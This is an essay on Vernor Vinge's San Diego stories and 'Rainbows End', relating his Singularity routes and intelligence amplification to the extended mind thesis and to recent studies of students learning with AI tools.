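# Rainbows End and Vernor Vinge's fiction of gradual intelligence amplification through wearable computing

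## Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence and the three San Diego stories

*Rainbows End* is a 2006 science fiction novel by Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American mathematician and computer scientist who taught at San Diego State University until 2000 and then wrote full-time. It is the longest of three linked works, which also include "Fast Times at Fairmont High" (2001) and "Synthetic Serendipity" (2004). All three take place in San Diego in the 2020s, among people who wear computers in their clothes, see computer images through contact lenses and rely on the network and one another for much of their thinking. People become more capable gradually, without anyone switching on a superhuman machine, and some of them lose a good deal in the process.

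Vinge is better known for predicting a faster route to superhuman intelligence. He made "the Singularity" a common term for its arrival, which he usually described as sudden and as leaving ordinary people behind. But he also hoped for a slower route, in which humans would be part of what becomes superhuman. The San Diego stories are the closest he came to showing the early years of such a change, so they are a fair place to ask whether it would be gentler.

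### The Singularity and the ways to reach it

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) defined the Singularity as the prospect that, with technology, we may fairly soon "create (or become) creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". What happens after that, he wrote, is as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. The phrase "or become" is important here because becoming such a creature is a different prospect from building one.

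Vinge first used the word "singularity" in this sense in 1982, on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference, as he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003. The statistician I. J. Good had already argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each could build a cleverer successor and human intelligence would fall far behind. Vinge accepted this argument, but in his version the process need not start with a machine.

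The full argument is in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes:

- Someone develops computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with the people using them, wake up as a single superhuman entity.
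- The interface between person and computer becomes so close that one can reasonably call the user superhumanly intelligent.
- Biological science improves the human intellect directly.

In a later interview with Richard Marshall, Vinge named five trajectories: Artificial Intelligence, Internet, Intelligence Amplification, Biomedical and Digital Gaia. Digital Gaia was the addition. In it, the microprocessors embedded in ordinary objects form a network that becomes a superhuman being, so that reality itself seems to wake up. The 1993 paper had mentioned this only in passing. In notes for a 2010 conference talk, Vinge (2010) called it a clear-cut and credible path, and described it as sensors, logic and devices that act on the world, spread through all our artifacts and through ourselves. It is easy to confuse with the Internet route because both depend on networks, but the Internet route includes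 humanity in the resulting being, while Digital Gaia could exist without us.

Three of the five routes keep humans involved: Intelligence Amplification, the Internet route and the Biomedical route. Vinge told Marshall that their great virtue was giving people a way to guide the transition and make sure that both physical humans and humanlike minds survive it. But he didn't think the human share would stay large. According to the 2010 notes, the human side of a network is limited to a few billion people however good the connections get, while the machine side can grow much more.

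The 1993 paper also distinguishes two grades of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind of human quality running very fast, while "strong superhumanity" is better in kind. Vinge illustrates the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would produce any human insight. The distinction helps in reading the San Diego stories, where people fairly clearly get quicker but it is much harder to tell whether anyone is becoming a different kind of mind.

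### Soft and hard takeoff

The routes differ in who or what becomes superhuman. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) also distinguished transitions by their speed. A soft takeoff lasts years, perhaps with no agreement afterwards about when it began or ended. A hard takeoff is over in a very short time, perhaps less than 100 hours, without obvious warning signs. Vinge found many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff, though any change that large made him nervous. He compared a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake and thought it quite possibly beyond any rational planning. It might come as a side effect of an innocent experiment or as the climax of an arms race.

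Vinge's answers lean different ways on whether he expected a soft or a hard takeoff. He told Marshall that the Internet route looked like a plausible soft takeoff and that the others could go either way, perhaps depending on whether the setting was a military arms race. In the 2005 notes he granted the hard takeoff plausibility, "even likelihood". According to Gizmodo's report on his 2008 essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, he expected a hard takeoff, probably from intentional research. He seems to have wanted people to try for a soft takeoff more than he expected one to happen.

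### What the 1993 paper claims for intelligence amplification

Intelligence amplification, or IA, means raising a person's mental ability by joining the person closely to computers, rather than building a separate artificial mind. In 1993, Vinge thought it was already under way, mostly without its developers noticing. He counted every improvement in our ability to find and share information as some increase over natural intelligence. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get the top score on any written intelligence test.

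That is a very low standard for IA. If a better search tool qualifies, IA is certainly happening, but this is little evidence of whether it will ever produce anything superhuman.

He also thought it very likely that IA was a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI. He reasoned that the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans, so building on what we are ought to be easier than first working out what that is and then making machines with all the same qualities. He offered two precedents, which he called conjectural, for the idea that new kinds of being tend to grow out of partnerships with old ones. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that cooperation between organisms drives evolution.

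This gives intelligence amplification a head start, but it doesn't show that a human mind with attachments can keep improving once the easy gains are gone. The human is the one part of the system that nobody designed and nobody fully understands. An easier route also isn't necessarily a safer one, and Vinge ends the paper much less confident about safety. He didn't call for cuts to AI research, and he expected work on AI and work on amplification to benefit from each other's results.

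The paper then becomes practical and lists projects that computer science departments of the day could have taken on:

- Pair people with machines on problems usually left to machines alone, such as hill-climbing (searching for the best solution by repeated small improvements), and build displays that let human intuition steer the search.
- Combine the graphic power of computers with human taste in art, aiming at a real merger of competence instead of a labor-saving tool.
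- Let teams of one human and one computer enter chess tournaments.
- Build interfaces that give access to computers and the network without tying the user to a desk.
- Make decision support systems more symmetrical, so that the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user.
- Use local networks to make human teams more effective than their members, and treat the group as a "combination organism".
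- Exploit the worldwide Internet as a joint human and machine tool.

Vinge thought the last of these was moving fastest and might bring on the Singularity before anything else. As evidence, he pointed to Usenet, a network of discussion groups where administrators answered each other's questions. He called it a "group mind" and thought the computer systems of 1993 would have collapsed under their own complexity without it. He also warned that, in a political setting, team software would simply enforce the power of whoever made the rules.

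Other projects Vinge proposed would connect computers directly to the brain. He thought such a link might be feasible at low data rates, and that even 100 bits per second would help stroke victims. Tapping the optic nerve might yield a megabit per second, but would require an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. He also proposed giving the brains of animal embryos access to simulated neural structures, to see what would grow.

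Much of what the San Diego stories depict already appears in the half of this program that does not involve electrodes. "Wearing", the stories' word for using computers built into clothing, is the interface that frees the user from the desk, and the teams of pupils and analysts are a highly developed form of groupware. The stories mostly leave out the electrodes described in the paper.

### The chimpanzee and the empty Earth

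Vinge had written about IA for decades by then, and in his earlier treatments it isn't gradual at all.

Vinge began "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, as a high school senior, and the magazine *Analog* published it in 1966. In his notes to the story in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he says he wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. His younger sister told him the idea sounded pretty dull apart from the part about the chimpanzee, so he wrote about the chimpanzee.

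Norman Simmons is a laboratory chimp whose brain works with an advanced optical computer over a secret wireless link that passes through solid rock and carries more than a billion bits per second. The engineers programmed the computer from the United States government's central files, and its connection to those files stayed live. Over about six weeks Norman takes in nearly a quadrillion bits, everything the government knows. At first the facts swamp him, and even a glance at a truck brings up its maintenance manual. With practice he learns to call up only what he needs, and then, terrified of punishment, he runs away. In under six hours he gets out of the most secure site in the country, evades a large armed force and deduces the existence of a Soviet spy ring that American intelligence had overlooked. He gets only about fifteen miles from his computer before the signal delay grows too long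 for the two halves of his mind to stay coordinated, and his thoughts break up into noise.

The general in charge wants to suppress the project because, he argues, the rest of humanity couldn't outthink whoever went first. Then he learns that the Soviets have wired up a dog and that one of their leaders plans to go next, and he concludes that America has to get there first. The story presents IA as a hard takeoff, with a secret laboratory, a single subject and an arms race. It also anticipates an argument in the 1993 paper that each advance offers such a compelling advantage that banning it only lets someone else get it.

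Vinge never wrote the sequel about the first amplified human. He once tried something similar, but John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) calls the verdict silly, since Campbell had been printing stories about space travel decades before NASA existed. The comparison is only partly fair, because a writer can describe a rocket from the outside, while the difficulty with an amplified mind is describing its thoughts. But it suggests that a writer could get around Campbell's objection by showing what amplified people do without describing what they think.

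In the same 2001 volume as "Fast Times at Fairmont High", Vinge advised writers to keep supermen offstage or to show them as children or in disguise. He added as a joke that one could also write about a superman who had gone senile. The San Diego works are full of gifted schoolchildren, their most capable character appears only as a cartoon rabbit, and the hero of the novel is an old man recovering from Alzheimer's disease. It is unclear whether Vinge was following his own advice on purpose.

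*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) never shows humanity's transformation, only the emptied Earth afterward. Its characters have traveled into the far future inside stasis fields, bubbles in which time stands still, and they emerge into a murder mystery. By then, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*, an evolving humanity has long since left Earth behind. Vinge told Marshall that the novel, like "Bookworm, Run!", was one of his stories about amplified intelligence.

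### The San Diego works

"Fast Times at Fairmont High" first appeared in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, which Tor Books published in November 2001. It won the 2002 Hugo Award for best novella. In 2003 Vinge told Blaschke that his next novel would be a prequel to it. "Synthetic Serendipity", which appeared in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2004, is close to an extract from that novel, *Rainbows End*, with some names and details changed. Tor published *Rainbows End*, whose title deliberately omits the apostrophe, in May 2006. It won the 2007 Hugo for best novel and the Locus Award for best science fiction novel. Vinge then put the whole text online as a free download, as Boing Boing (2007) reported that November. Characters recur across the three works with altered names and circumstances, so the works don't form one continuous history.

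The novel takes place in 2025. Robert Gu, a celebrated but deeply unpleasant poet, recovers from Alzheimer's disease thanks to new medicine and finds that he has missed the revolution in wearable computing. He lives with his son Bob and daughter-in-law Alice, both Marine officers, and their daughter Miri, and takes remedial classes at the local high school alongside teenagers such as Juan Orozco. Three intelligence officers, Alfred Vaz of India, Keiko Mitsuri of Japan and Günberk Braun of the European Union, are secretly investigating a conspiracy that seems to lead to a laboratory in San Diego. It involves YGBM, short for "You-Gotta-Believe-Me", a technology of irresistible persuasion. The officers hire a hacker called Rabbit, and Regina Schroeder, in a *Booklist* review on Macmillan's *Rainbows End* page, calls Robert a perfect dupe. A Mysterious Stranger, who is Rabbit under another name,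 offers Robert a chance to regain his old gifts. Far Sector (2006) notes that Robert doesn't know the Stranger is connected with Vaz's own plans. Some of Robert's elderly former colleagues are protesting against a project that destroys the university library's books as it scans them. He and his friends use the protest as cover to get into the laboratory, and Miri and one of his classmates follow them. The break-in and a showdown over the library make up what the reviewer Chad Orzel calls the grand finale.

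Vinge dedicated the book "To the Internet-based cognitive tools that are changing our lives" and named Wikipedia, Google and eBay, along with others of their kind still to come. In *Superhuman Imagination*, a 2007 interview in Reason, he said he saw the Internet of the day as a test bed for coordinating people, databases and computers, and hoped these services were early signs of much more spectacular developments. He meant "cognitive tools" literally. Each of the three uses software to combine the contributions of very large numbers of strangers into something none could produce alone, which is the earliest stage of the Internet route.

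The three works do not all fit neatly under that one route. In his 2005 talk, Vinge cites "Fast Times at Fairmont High" as an example of both networks of tiny distributed devices and amplification through bioscience, while his example of a close link between human and computer is "Bookworm, Run!". He was even less definite about the novel. In his 2007 notes, he describes a hopeful future in which the Singularity never happens and ordinary people, given hope, information and communication, quickly start behaving more wisely than their elites. He wrote that *Rainbows End* might illustrate that future, depending on how one interprets "the evidence of incipiently transhuman players".

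## The schoolchildren of "Fast Times at Fairmont High"

The children are the obvious place to look for a different kind of mind in the San Diego works. "Fast Times at Fairmont High" follows Juan Orozco, a thirteen-year-old eighth grader, through the week of his final exams. Like everyone he knows, he is growing up with wearable computers that lay images over most of what he sees. He also has a private advantage in the tiny blue pills that he hides in his bedroom and takes once a week.

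Fairmont is a junior high school with a good reputation and a motto about trying very hard not to become obsolete. The pupils assume this applies mainly to the teachers. Its exams differ mostly in how much help a pupil may use:

- **Mathematics:** pupils work alone with their own software, without teammates or research outside the classroom.
- **Unlimited project:** teams may use anything they can legally get hold of. To pass, a team has to bring in three times the tuition fee for each member.
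- **Local project:** team members work together in person. They may use their own computers and a local network, but not the global network, remote partners or any other outside help.
- **Unaided skills:** pupils have no network and no computers at all. The school sends them somewhere safe, perhaps an Amish village or an out-of-date suburb. They call this the naked exam.

There is also a vocational exam, in which they have to learn something dull very quickly.

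The naked exam causes a row at the school assembly. Someone, apparently a father speaking through his daughter's image, complains that the children have had civilization around them all their lives and are excellent at using it, so taking it away only puts them at risk. He adds that the school will have them chipping stone next. The headmaster, Mr. Alcalde, replies that unaided skills are the best protection when systems fail, and that the school hasn't educated its graduates properly if they can't cope with an outage or even a disaster. He has nothing against technology, and runs the assembly through a shared overlay.

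The local project, which drives the plot, tests whether pupils can work face to face without their distant helpers, and part of the grade depends on cooperating with somebody very different. Juan's partner is Miri Gu, who is brilliant at languages, got full marks in mathematics and doesn't seem to like him. According to the publisher's summary in SFFaudio's *Review of Fast Times at Fairmont High by Vernor Vinge*, the project takes them to Torrey Pines, a protected stretch of coast in San Diego, to find out what is going on there. The programmer and cryptographer Hal Finney (2002), in *Vinge's Fast Times*, complained that the children spend too much of the story wandering around there in the fog at night before they make a surprising and rather unlikely discovery. Finney doesn't reveal the discovery, but a review on the blog Speculiction (2014) mentions mice.

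### Competence that runs against age

Most of the ten problems in the mathematics exam are harder than those in the old Putnam, a notoriously difficult annual contest for North American undergraduates. Only two pupils get all ten right. Juan, whom Vinge presents as an ordinary pupil, misses four. Finney notes that the children also take only a couple of hours to learn a programming language that Juan's father spent three years on.

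Juan's father, Luis, is the story's warning against spending years on one skill. He made great sacrifices to become a software engineer and likes to joke that he is one of the world's leading experts in a language called Regna 5. He studied for three years and earned a salary for two before the skill lost its value. Now he drifts around the house, and at dinner he fills the kitchen with floating images from soap operas. Juan promises himself that he will take days instead of years to learn whatever is best, and then learn whatever replaces it.

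He also faces competition from younger students. Eighth graders keep well away from the fifth graders, whom Finney says they fear. Finney describes an upside-down society in which competence falls with age and adults are helpless next to children in junior high. The school arranges for a thirteen-year-old to do his local project with seventeen- and eighteen-year-olds at another school, and Alcalde says the older students are keen to see what Fairmont's best can do.

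Garcia (2002), in *New Vernor Vinge collection includes a new story*, described the same pattern more modestly, as young people being more expert with computer interfaces than their elders. That is much easier to believe, but it is a different claim, because someone can be more skilled with an interface without being more intelligent.

Juan's mother doesn't fit the pattern. Isabel Orozco makes her living answering questions about San Diego County, in hundreds of small jobs that mostly take seconds or minutes, and she knows the county and its data better than anyone in the world. Hardly any of this work depends on the latest technology. Juan loves her and thinks her business is a dead end, but her knowledge has kept its value while her husband's has not, presumably because his was tied to a tool and hers is about a place. Older people in this story are at a disadvantage because they are slower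 to replace one skill with another. Most skills in their world become obsolete within a couple of years, so that speed is close to general competence, but people like Isabel can still make a living without it.

### The blue pills and Bertie Todd

According to Speculiction, Juan takes the pills to retain more in class because he is afraid of falling behind. He expects them to help him excel in the vocational exam, and they seem to help him learn new interfaces, but they do little for pure mathematics. The school forbids drugs and implants, and when Alcalde, the headmaster, repeats the ban at the assembly, Juan is fairly sure Alcalde is looking at him. The pills are presumably why Vinge later listed the novella as an example of amplification through bioscience.

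They also spoil Juan's judgment of other people. His classmate Annette can find and arrange video clips as fluently as speech. Juan decides that she is a kind of genius, then wonders whether there are other kinds of blue pills.

As far as we know, Bertie Todd doesn't need pills. He is Juan's oldest friend at Fairmont and attends the school from Chicago, appearing as an image. He is hopeless at abstract problems but outstanding at getting the right answers out of other people. He all but admits to Juan that this is how he got a perfect score in mathematics. If he did cheat and nobody caught him, he suggests, that would prove that all the talk about isolated skills is academic nonsense.

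For the unlimited project, Bertie wants to develop biodegradable localizers, the cheap network nodes that people scatter everywhere and that become toxic litter when they fail. He can't do the chemistry, but he has, or says he has, contacts in Siberia and in Chinese software cooperatives, and he belongs to a committee posing as a single graduate student at MIT. Annette gossips with him, believing he is an old lady from Armonk.

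*Rainbows End* has a similar figure in Rabbit, a fixer whom nobody can identify. Vinge introduces Bertie with more background, including a home city, parents who pay extra for remote attendance, and a school in Illinois that expects him to attend in person for the local project. Juan knows about at least some of his false identities. Still, Bertie's friends know him almost entirely as an image, and when Juan invites him to fly out and stay for the exam, he brushes the idea aside. In a world where a committee can enroll as a student, this is rather thin evidence that Bertie is a boy in Chicago. A reader can reasonably suspect that he is something else, but has more reason to take him at face value than with Rabbit.

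### Finney's objection

Finney, an enthusiastic reader, found the wearable technology "absolutely amazing and completely believable", as far beyond existing media as the Internet was beyond the telephone. But he didn't believe the rise in intelligence. He argued that better connections and displays don't clearly produce the competence Vinge gives these children. The pills didn't make the rise more believable, because they have no grounding in current science and most pupils don't take them, even though the school expects all pupils to master the same skills.

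The cheating did convince him. Many pupils seemed to cheat, adults could hardly ever catch them, and he got the impression that the school looked the other way because finding help on the network would be useful all their lives. (It isn't quite that relaxed. Fairmont punishes identity theft severely, for one thing.)

Dyer-Bennet (2002), another early reader, was easier to persuade. The review in *Book Note* said the story felt as though it took place shortly before the Singularity, with people visibly changing. This is a fair description of the story's effect, but it doesn't explain what was changing them, which Finney wanted to know.

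Vinge does explain how the children do the mathematics, and the explanation has little to do with displays. Juan credits his result to symbolic software, which manipulates equations as formulas, and to his teacher's long lectures on heuristics, or rules of thumb for attacking a problem. With practice and good software, ordinary children have a decent chance at problems that would have baffled some of the brightest students of the twentieth century. Unlike Putnam contestants, who use pencil and paper, they steer a program that does much of the work.

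This makes the feat much more plausible, though readers could object that the mathematical skill is the software's rather than the children's.

### The pupil plus the network

The best reply to that complaint is that nobody in the story normally works without a computer, so perhaps the pupil should be assessed together with the software and the network. The philosophers Clark and Chalmers give this reply a serious foundation in *The Extended Mind* (1998).

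Clark and Chalmers start with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape in one's head takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with an implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. Most of us would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job, and the only obvious difference is that it is outside the skull. They conclude that if we would call a process thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens elsewhere.

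They then extend the argument from processes to beliefs. Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was there even before she searched her memory, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to deny that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. What matters is the role the information plays:

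- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He trusts it automatically.
- He consciously accepted it at some point in the past, though they are unsure whether this condition is necessary.

The philosopher Brie Gertler separates these two steps and calls the one about beliefs more contentious. The defense of Fairmont depends mostly on the step about cognitive processing, because Juan's symbolic software is much closer to the Tetris button than to Otto's notebook.

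Clark and Chalmers doubted that the Internet would usually count as part of a person's beliefs, unless that person was "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting". The first two traits describe an eighth grader at Fairmont very well. Clark and Chalmers also suggest that as a person learns, the brain may develop to complement the tools around it, as it does with language. If so, Juan might get more out of the network than Luis does because he learned to think with it, while Luis had to add it to habits he already had.

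### Where the reply fails

However, this defense doesn't fully answer Finney, because he doubted how good the thinking would be, and Clark and Chalmers are concerned with where thinking takes place. Treating Juan and his software as one system lets us count the software's contribution when we judge the thinking, but it doesn't make the system any cleverer.

It also can't explain much of the age gradient. Luis can reach the same network as his son, so the difference between them has to come from the people themselves or from how well each works with the network. Early exposure might account for that difference, but it is a weak explanation for why thirteen-year-olds should fear children three years younger, who presumably grew up with much the same equipment. Vinge may be exaggerating here for comic effect.

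Another problem is that the network can go down. Clark and Chalmers take this seriously and describe a "Naked Mind" made up only of the abilities a person can always bring along. On this picture, Otto's notebook is an optional extra because he can lose it. They are sympathetic, but reply that brains are also unreliable. People sleep, get drunk and suffer injuries, and we don't say their beliefs vanish each time. A resource only has to be there in most situations where it is needed.

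That works for Otto, who can't read his notebook in the shower, but it works less well for a whole society. When one person loses a notebook or falls asleep, other people can help, whereas a large network failure disables everyone's outside resources at once, quite possibly during an emergency. Alcalde's naked exam is designed for this case. Even if the extended mind is a real mind, he has good reason to ask how much of it would survive such a failure.

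Bertie exposes a further weakness. Clark and Chalmers allow that other people can be part of one's mind, as when one partner in a close couple remembers names for both, but they require a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility. Juan relies heavily on Bertie but doesn't trust him, and he dreads the days-long silences that Bertie imposes when annoyed. Bertie's own helpers often have no idea whom they are helping. Unlike Otto's notebook, other people can have purposes that conflict with those of the person whose mind they are supposed to extend.

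### What happens when real students use AI

Some of this dispute can now be tested by experiment. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* cites a nationally representative 2025 RAND survey in which 54% of American middle and high school students reported using AI for school. Stanford Report's *What happens to learning when AI does the thinking for us?* (2026) describes a trade-off in which students who hand over mental work may be freer to pursue their ideas but may also miss the effort that would have taught them something.

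The best available summary is *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford review from November. It drew on a repository of 1,686 papers and found only 52 with strong causal evidence. This strictness seems justified because Sawchuk (2026), in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*, reported that the large syntheses that rate AI in education highly are deeply flawed. But it leaves a small body of evidence, mostly about university students and short periods. Schwartz (2026) covered the review for Education Week in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* and stressed that almost all of the promising uses came with caveats.

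The evidence supports Vinge on what a student and a machine can do together. The March 2026 edition of the review *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found that AI tools significantly improved students' performance in mathematics practice, programming projects and writing while they had access to them. Finney's doubts about the combined abilities of student and machine look much weaker than they did in 2002.

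*AI is in nearly every classroom* reports, citing the OECD's 2026 Digital Education Outlook, that the gains from AI often disappear and sometimes reverse once people stop using it. In one small trial in the Stanford review, Gardella and colleagues had 22 programmers at an American university work either with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, or with a human partner. About a week later the programmers repeated the tasks alone. Copilot had improved its users' work and reduced their workload at the time, but it brought no advantage in the retest, and their performance fell further than that of programmers who had worked with a human.

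This is roughly the naked exam, and it supports Alcalde's decision to hold one. It is harsher than Fairmont's mathematics exam or local project, though, because pupils keep their own computers for those.

How students use the AI may matter as much as whether they have it. Walker and colleagues conclude that students appear to learn more when they use it to understand new material than when they have it produce work for them, although neither use improves learning consistently. Contractor and Reyes, for example, had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay, with AI or with traditional resources. The AI group knew more immediately afterward and a week later. But students who mainly had the AI draft their essays wrote better ones with it and lost that advantage when they later wrote unaided. The comparison between kinds of use was exploratory, so it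 can't establish that the kind of use caused the difference.

Bertie's way of passing mathematics is clearly on the worse side of this divide, unlike Juan's lessons in heuristics. Bertie probably wouldn't mind, since he got full marks and never meant to learn any mathematics.

Another trial in the review bears on the gap between Juan and his father. Anand and Idan gave some of their 179 undergraduates, most of them engineers, access to ChatGPT for three days of study. Students who were better at prompting it, filtering its answers and checking them gained more, regardless of their grades and prior knowledge. Skill with ChatGPT therefore seems partly separate from ordinary academic ability, as it must be in Vinge's story for an average pupil like Juan to get ahead through his quickness with interfaces. Langreo (2026), in *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning*,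 reports that AI's effects on learning can differ with a child's age and the skill in question, but this does not show that the youngest users gain the most. Anand and Idan's students, all of college age, still differed widely in how well they used the tool.

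## Mike Villas and the wearable computer

The children in "Fast Times at Fairmont High" use their wearable computers so easily that readers learn little about how the machines work. "Synthetic Serendipity" explains more. *IEEE Spectrum* printed the story in July 2004 and followed it with an article on which parts of its world people were already building. Together, the story and the article cover most of the technology in all three San Diego works.

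*Synthetic Serendipity* (Vinge, 2004) follows Mike Villas, a student at Fairmont High who is good at games and close to failing mathematics. On the way to school, his friends, the twins Fred and Jerry Radner, talk him into sneaking into Pyramid Hill, an expensive amusement park. A stranger in the shape of a four-story dinosaur catches them, "eats" Fred and offers Mike money to befriend the elderly people who take adult education classes at his school. Mike realizes that he may be helping a blackmailer but takes the job anyway. In shop class, he and Xiaowen Xu, a former chip designer, build tiny flying machines, and he finds he likes being useful. He later compares the dinosaur's English with that of his teacher, Louise Chumlig, and Vinge leaves readers to conclude that the two are the same person.

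### From a twitch to a shared picture

Before the break-in, the boys are walking along a dry flood-control channel. Mike shrugs and twitches, and his wearable redraws the canyon in the style of a Japanese comic. Manzanita branches turn into tentacles, the houses get heavy timbers and pennants, and a castle appears on the hill. It is the home of a Grand Duke, who is really a local boy called Howie Fein. Howie does the most to maintain this belief circle, a group of people who share one imagined overlay. Mike adds spiky hair and big eyes to the twins.

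So far only Mike can see this. He sends his view to the twins and waits for them to "slide into consensus" with it. Fred looks up, accepts the imagery and calls it old stuff. Mike, who has practiced all week, lets the picture go, and the real world comes back in pieces, first the sky, then the landscape, then the people.

In *Mike Villas's World*, the companion article, Goldstein (2004) worked out how a shrug could do this, starting from existing medical equipment. Electrodes in the clothing pick up the faint electrical signals of contracting muscles. Conductive threads carry the amplified signals to chips that digitize them, and software determines whether the wearer moved on purpose. If so, it looks the movement up in a library of gestures. Telling whether a movement is deliberate is the difficult step, since people shrug and twitch all day without meaning to give a command. Goldstein thought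 that clothing able to do this without mistakes was still years away.

Skilled users also hide their gestures, a practice Vinge calls "ensemble coding". Mike runs background checks on his classmates while nodding brightly at Chumlig, using small movements and eye-controlled menus. The keen students in the front row have never learned this, so anyone can see their fingers tapping. *A Near-Term Vision for Everyware* (Lamantia, 2009), an interface designer's reading of the story, compares ensemble coding to the way businesspeople hid their BlackBerrys in meetings.

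Silent messages work the same way, except that the gestures spell out text. The twins exchange them with a glance. Chumlig pauses, and while everyone else thinks she is reading her notes, she sends Mike a threat in letters of flame. Ralston Blount, a very old retired university administrator, can receive a silent message but answers it out loud.

The wearable also needs Mike's exact position, or the castle would appear to slide around on the hill. The scattered localizers provide it. Each node sends a train of radio pulses to a neighbor and times the reply. If the reply arrives after a time *T*, and the neighbor took a time *t* to respond, the distance between them is *c*(*T* − *t*)/2, where *c* is the speed of light. One distance gives little information about direction, but each node shares measurements with about a dozen others within 10 to 20 meters, and the combined distances determine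 the shape of the whole cluster.

Vinge based his localizers on a real device that Robert Fleming and Cherie Kushner's company, Aether Wire & Location, had spent a decade developing, partly with military money. In 2004 it was the size of a pager and accurate to within a centimeter. Goldstein put the accuracy on Pyramid Hill at a fraction of a millimeter, which is much harder to achieve. An error of one millimeter corresponds to about seven trillionths of a second in the round trip.

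The localizers also aim the lasers that carry high-speed data, and they can hold cameras and other sensors. Where a localizer is missing, outsiders get only a blur. The twins choose such a gap for their break-in.

Contact lenses then draw the image on the retina. In 2004 the company Microvision sold bulky displays that did this with tiny scanning lasers, though only in red and blue because suitable green lasers didn't exist yet. Fitting the apparatus onto a contact lens would be harder, but John Lewis, a researcher at the company, insisted that he could build a prototype for $5 million to $10 million.

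Lenses can't supply touch, so Pyramid Hill has robots underneath the images. One of the largest is the dinosaur Mike calls Big Lizard. When Mike flicks his view back to reality, Fred is still covered in actual slime. Blair McIntyre of Georgia Tech pointed out to Goldstein that such a robot would need to be almost the same size and shape as the dinosaur, or it wouldn't bite people at the right moment. This limits the illusions quite a lot. Mike can make a house look like a castle by himself, but he can only lean on the castle where there is a real wall.

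Delay is the other limit. Will Wright, the creator of the computer game The Sims, told Goldstein that when players turned their heads, the virtual image lagged behind the real one, which makes most people feel sick. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, estimated the lag in his own room-sized systems at 40 to 50 milliseconds and thought that the realism Vinge describes required 10 or less. Distance alone can cause a longer delay than that, since signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond and need some 20 milliseconds to cross the United States.

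A wearable can avoid the delay if it stores what it needs in advance, such as the simulation of dinosaur teeth that it plays through Fred's shirt. That doesn't work for a live conversation between people on opposite coasts, because nobody knows in advance what the other person will do. Lanier wanted to put large computing centers midway between the participants to hide the delay by predicting each person's next frame, though the predictions would sometimes be wrong. His team had tried the idea in 2000, when they used a supercomputing center in Pittsburgh to link people in North Carolina and New York, who pushed virtual furniture around a shared room.

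### Permission and trust

In Vinge's world, strangers' machines constantly exchange images, money and instructions, and certificates help establish which machines to trust. Certificates already existed in 2004. An authority uses a secret key to sign a statement, such as one that a certain device belongs to the county. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if the statement has been changed.

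During the break-in, the boys get around this without forging anything. The twins' uncle works for County Flood Control and is careless with his access codes, so the twins have loaded his permissions onto a doctored localizer. Mike climbs a tree, knocks down the old node and sticks the new one to a branch. The surrounding nodes accept it, the network marks the boys as county employees, and they walk across the property line without paying.

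Big Lizard's offer has the opposite weakness. Mike can be confident of getting the money, because the payoff certificate floating in front of him tests valid and eBay backs it, but he has no idea who is paying or what for. Later he sends a couple of hundred queries, mostly to certificate authorities, hoping that somebody further up the chain has used a sound certificate stupidly. In both cases the cryptography works and the weak point is a person. An authority can also cancel certificates it has issued, as happens to Rabbit in the novel.

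The Department of Homeland Security has its own logic built into all hardware. The twins aren't worried, because the department cares only about its own mission and is notorious for not sharing what it learns with the police. In this story the logic is used only for surveillance, and a device's permissions determine what the device may do. But nobody can buy a computer without that logic, and people who trust the network are also trusting the department, knowingly or not.

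A group called the Friends of Privacy fights back by spreading so much false information about everyone that Mike has trouble establishing simple facts about a classmate.

Users don't fully control what they see either. The twins may decline to see Mike's castle, but every morning Fairmont covers its interior walls with school news that students have to see. The school also directs them with green arrows. Mike follows his while thinking about something else and finds that he has climbed two flights of stairs, because the administration has rearranged the building since yesterday. Lamantia thought this power over what another person sees raised critical questions about privacy, surveillance and control. The school's control is a small example of what Vinge warned about in 1993, that team software would enforce the power of whoever made the rules.

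### What the engineers were building

Vinge knew some of the people working on these devices. According to Goldstein, he kept up with the field through Fleming and Kushner and through Thad Starner, a Georgia Tech engineer who wore a computer himself. Starner carried the computer in a shoulder bag, with a display clipped to his glasses and a keyboard that fit in one hand.

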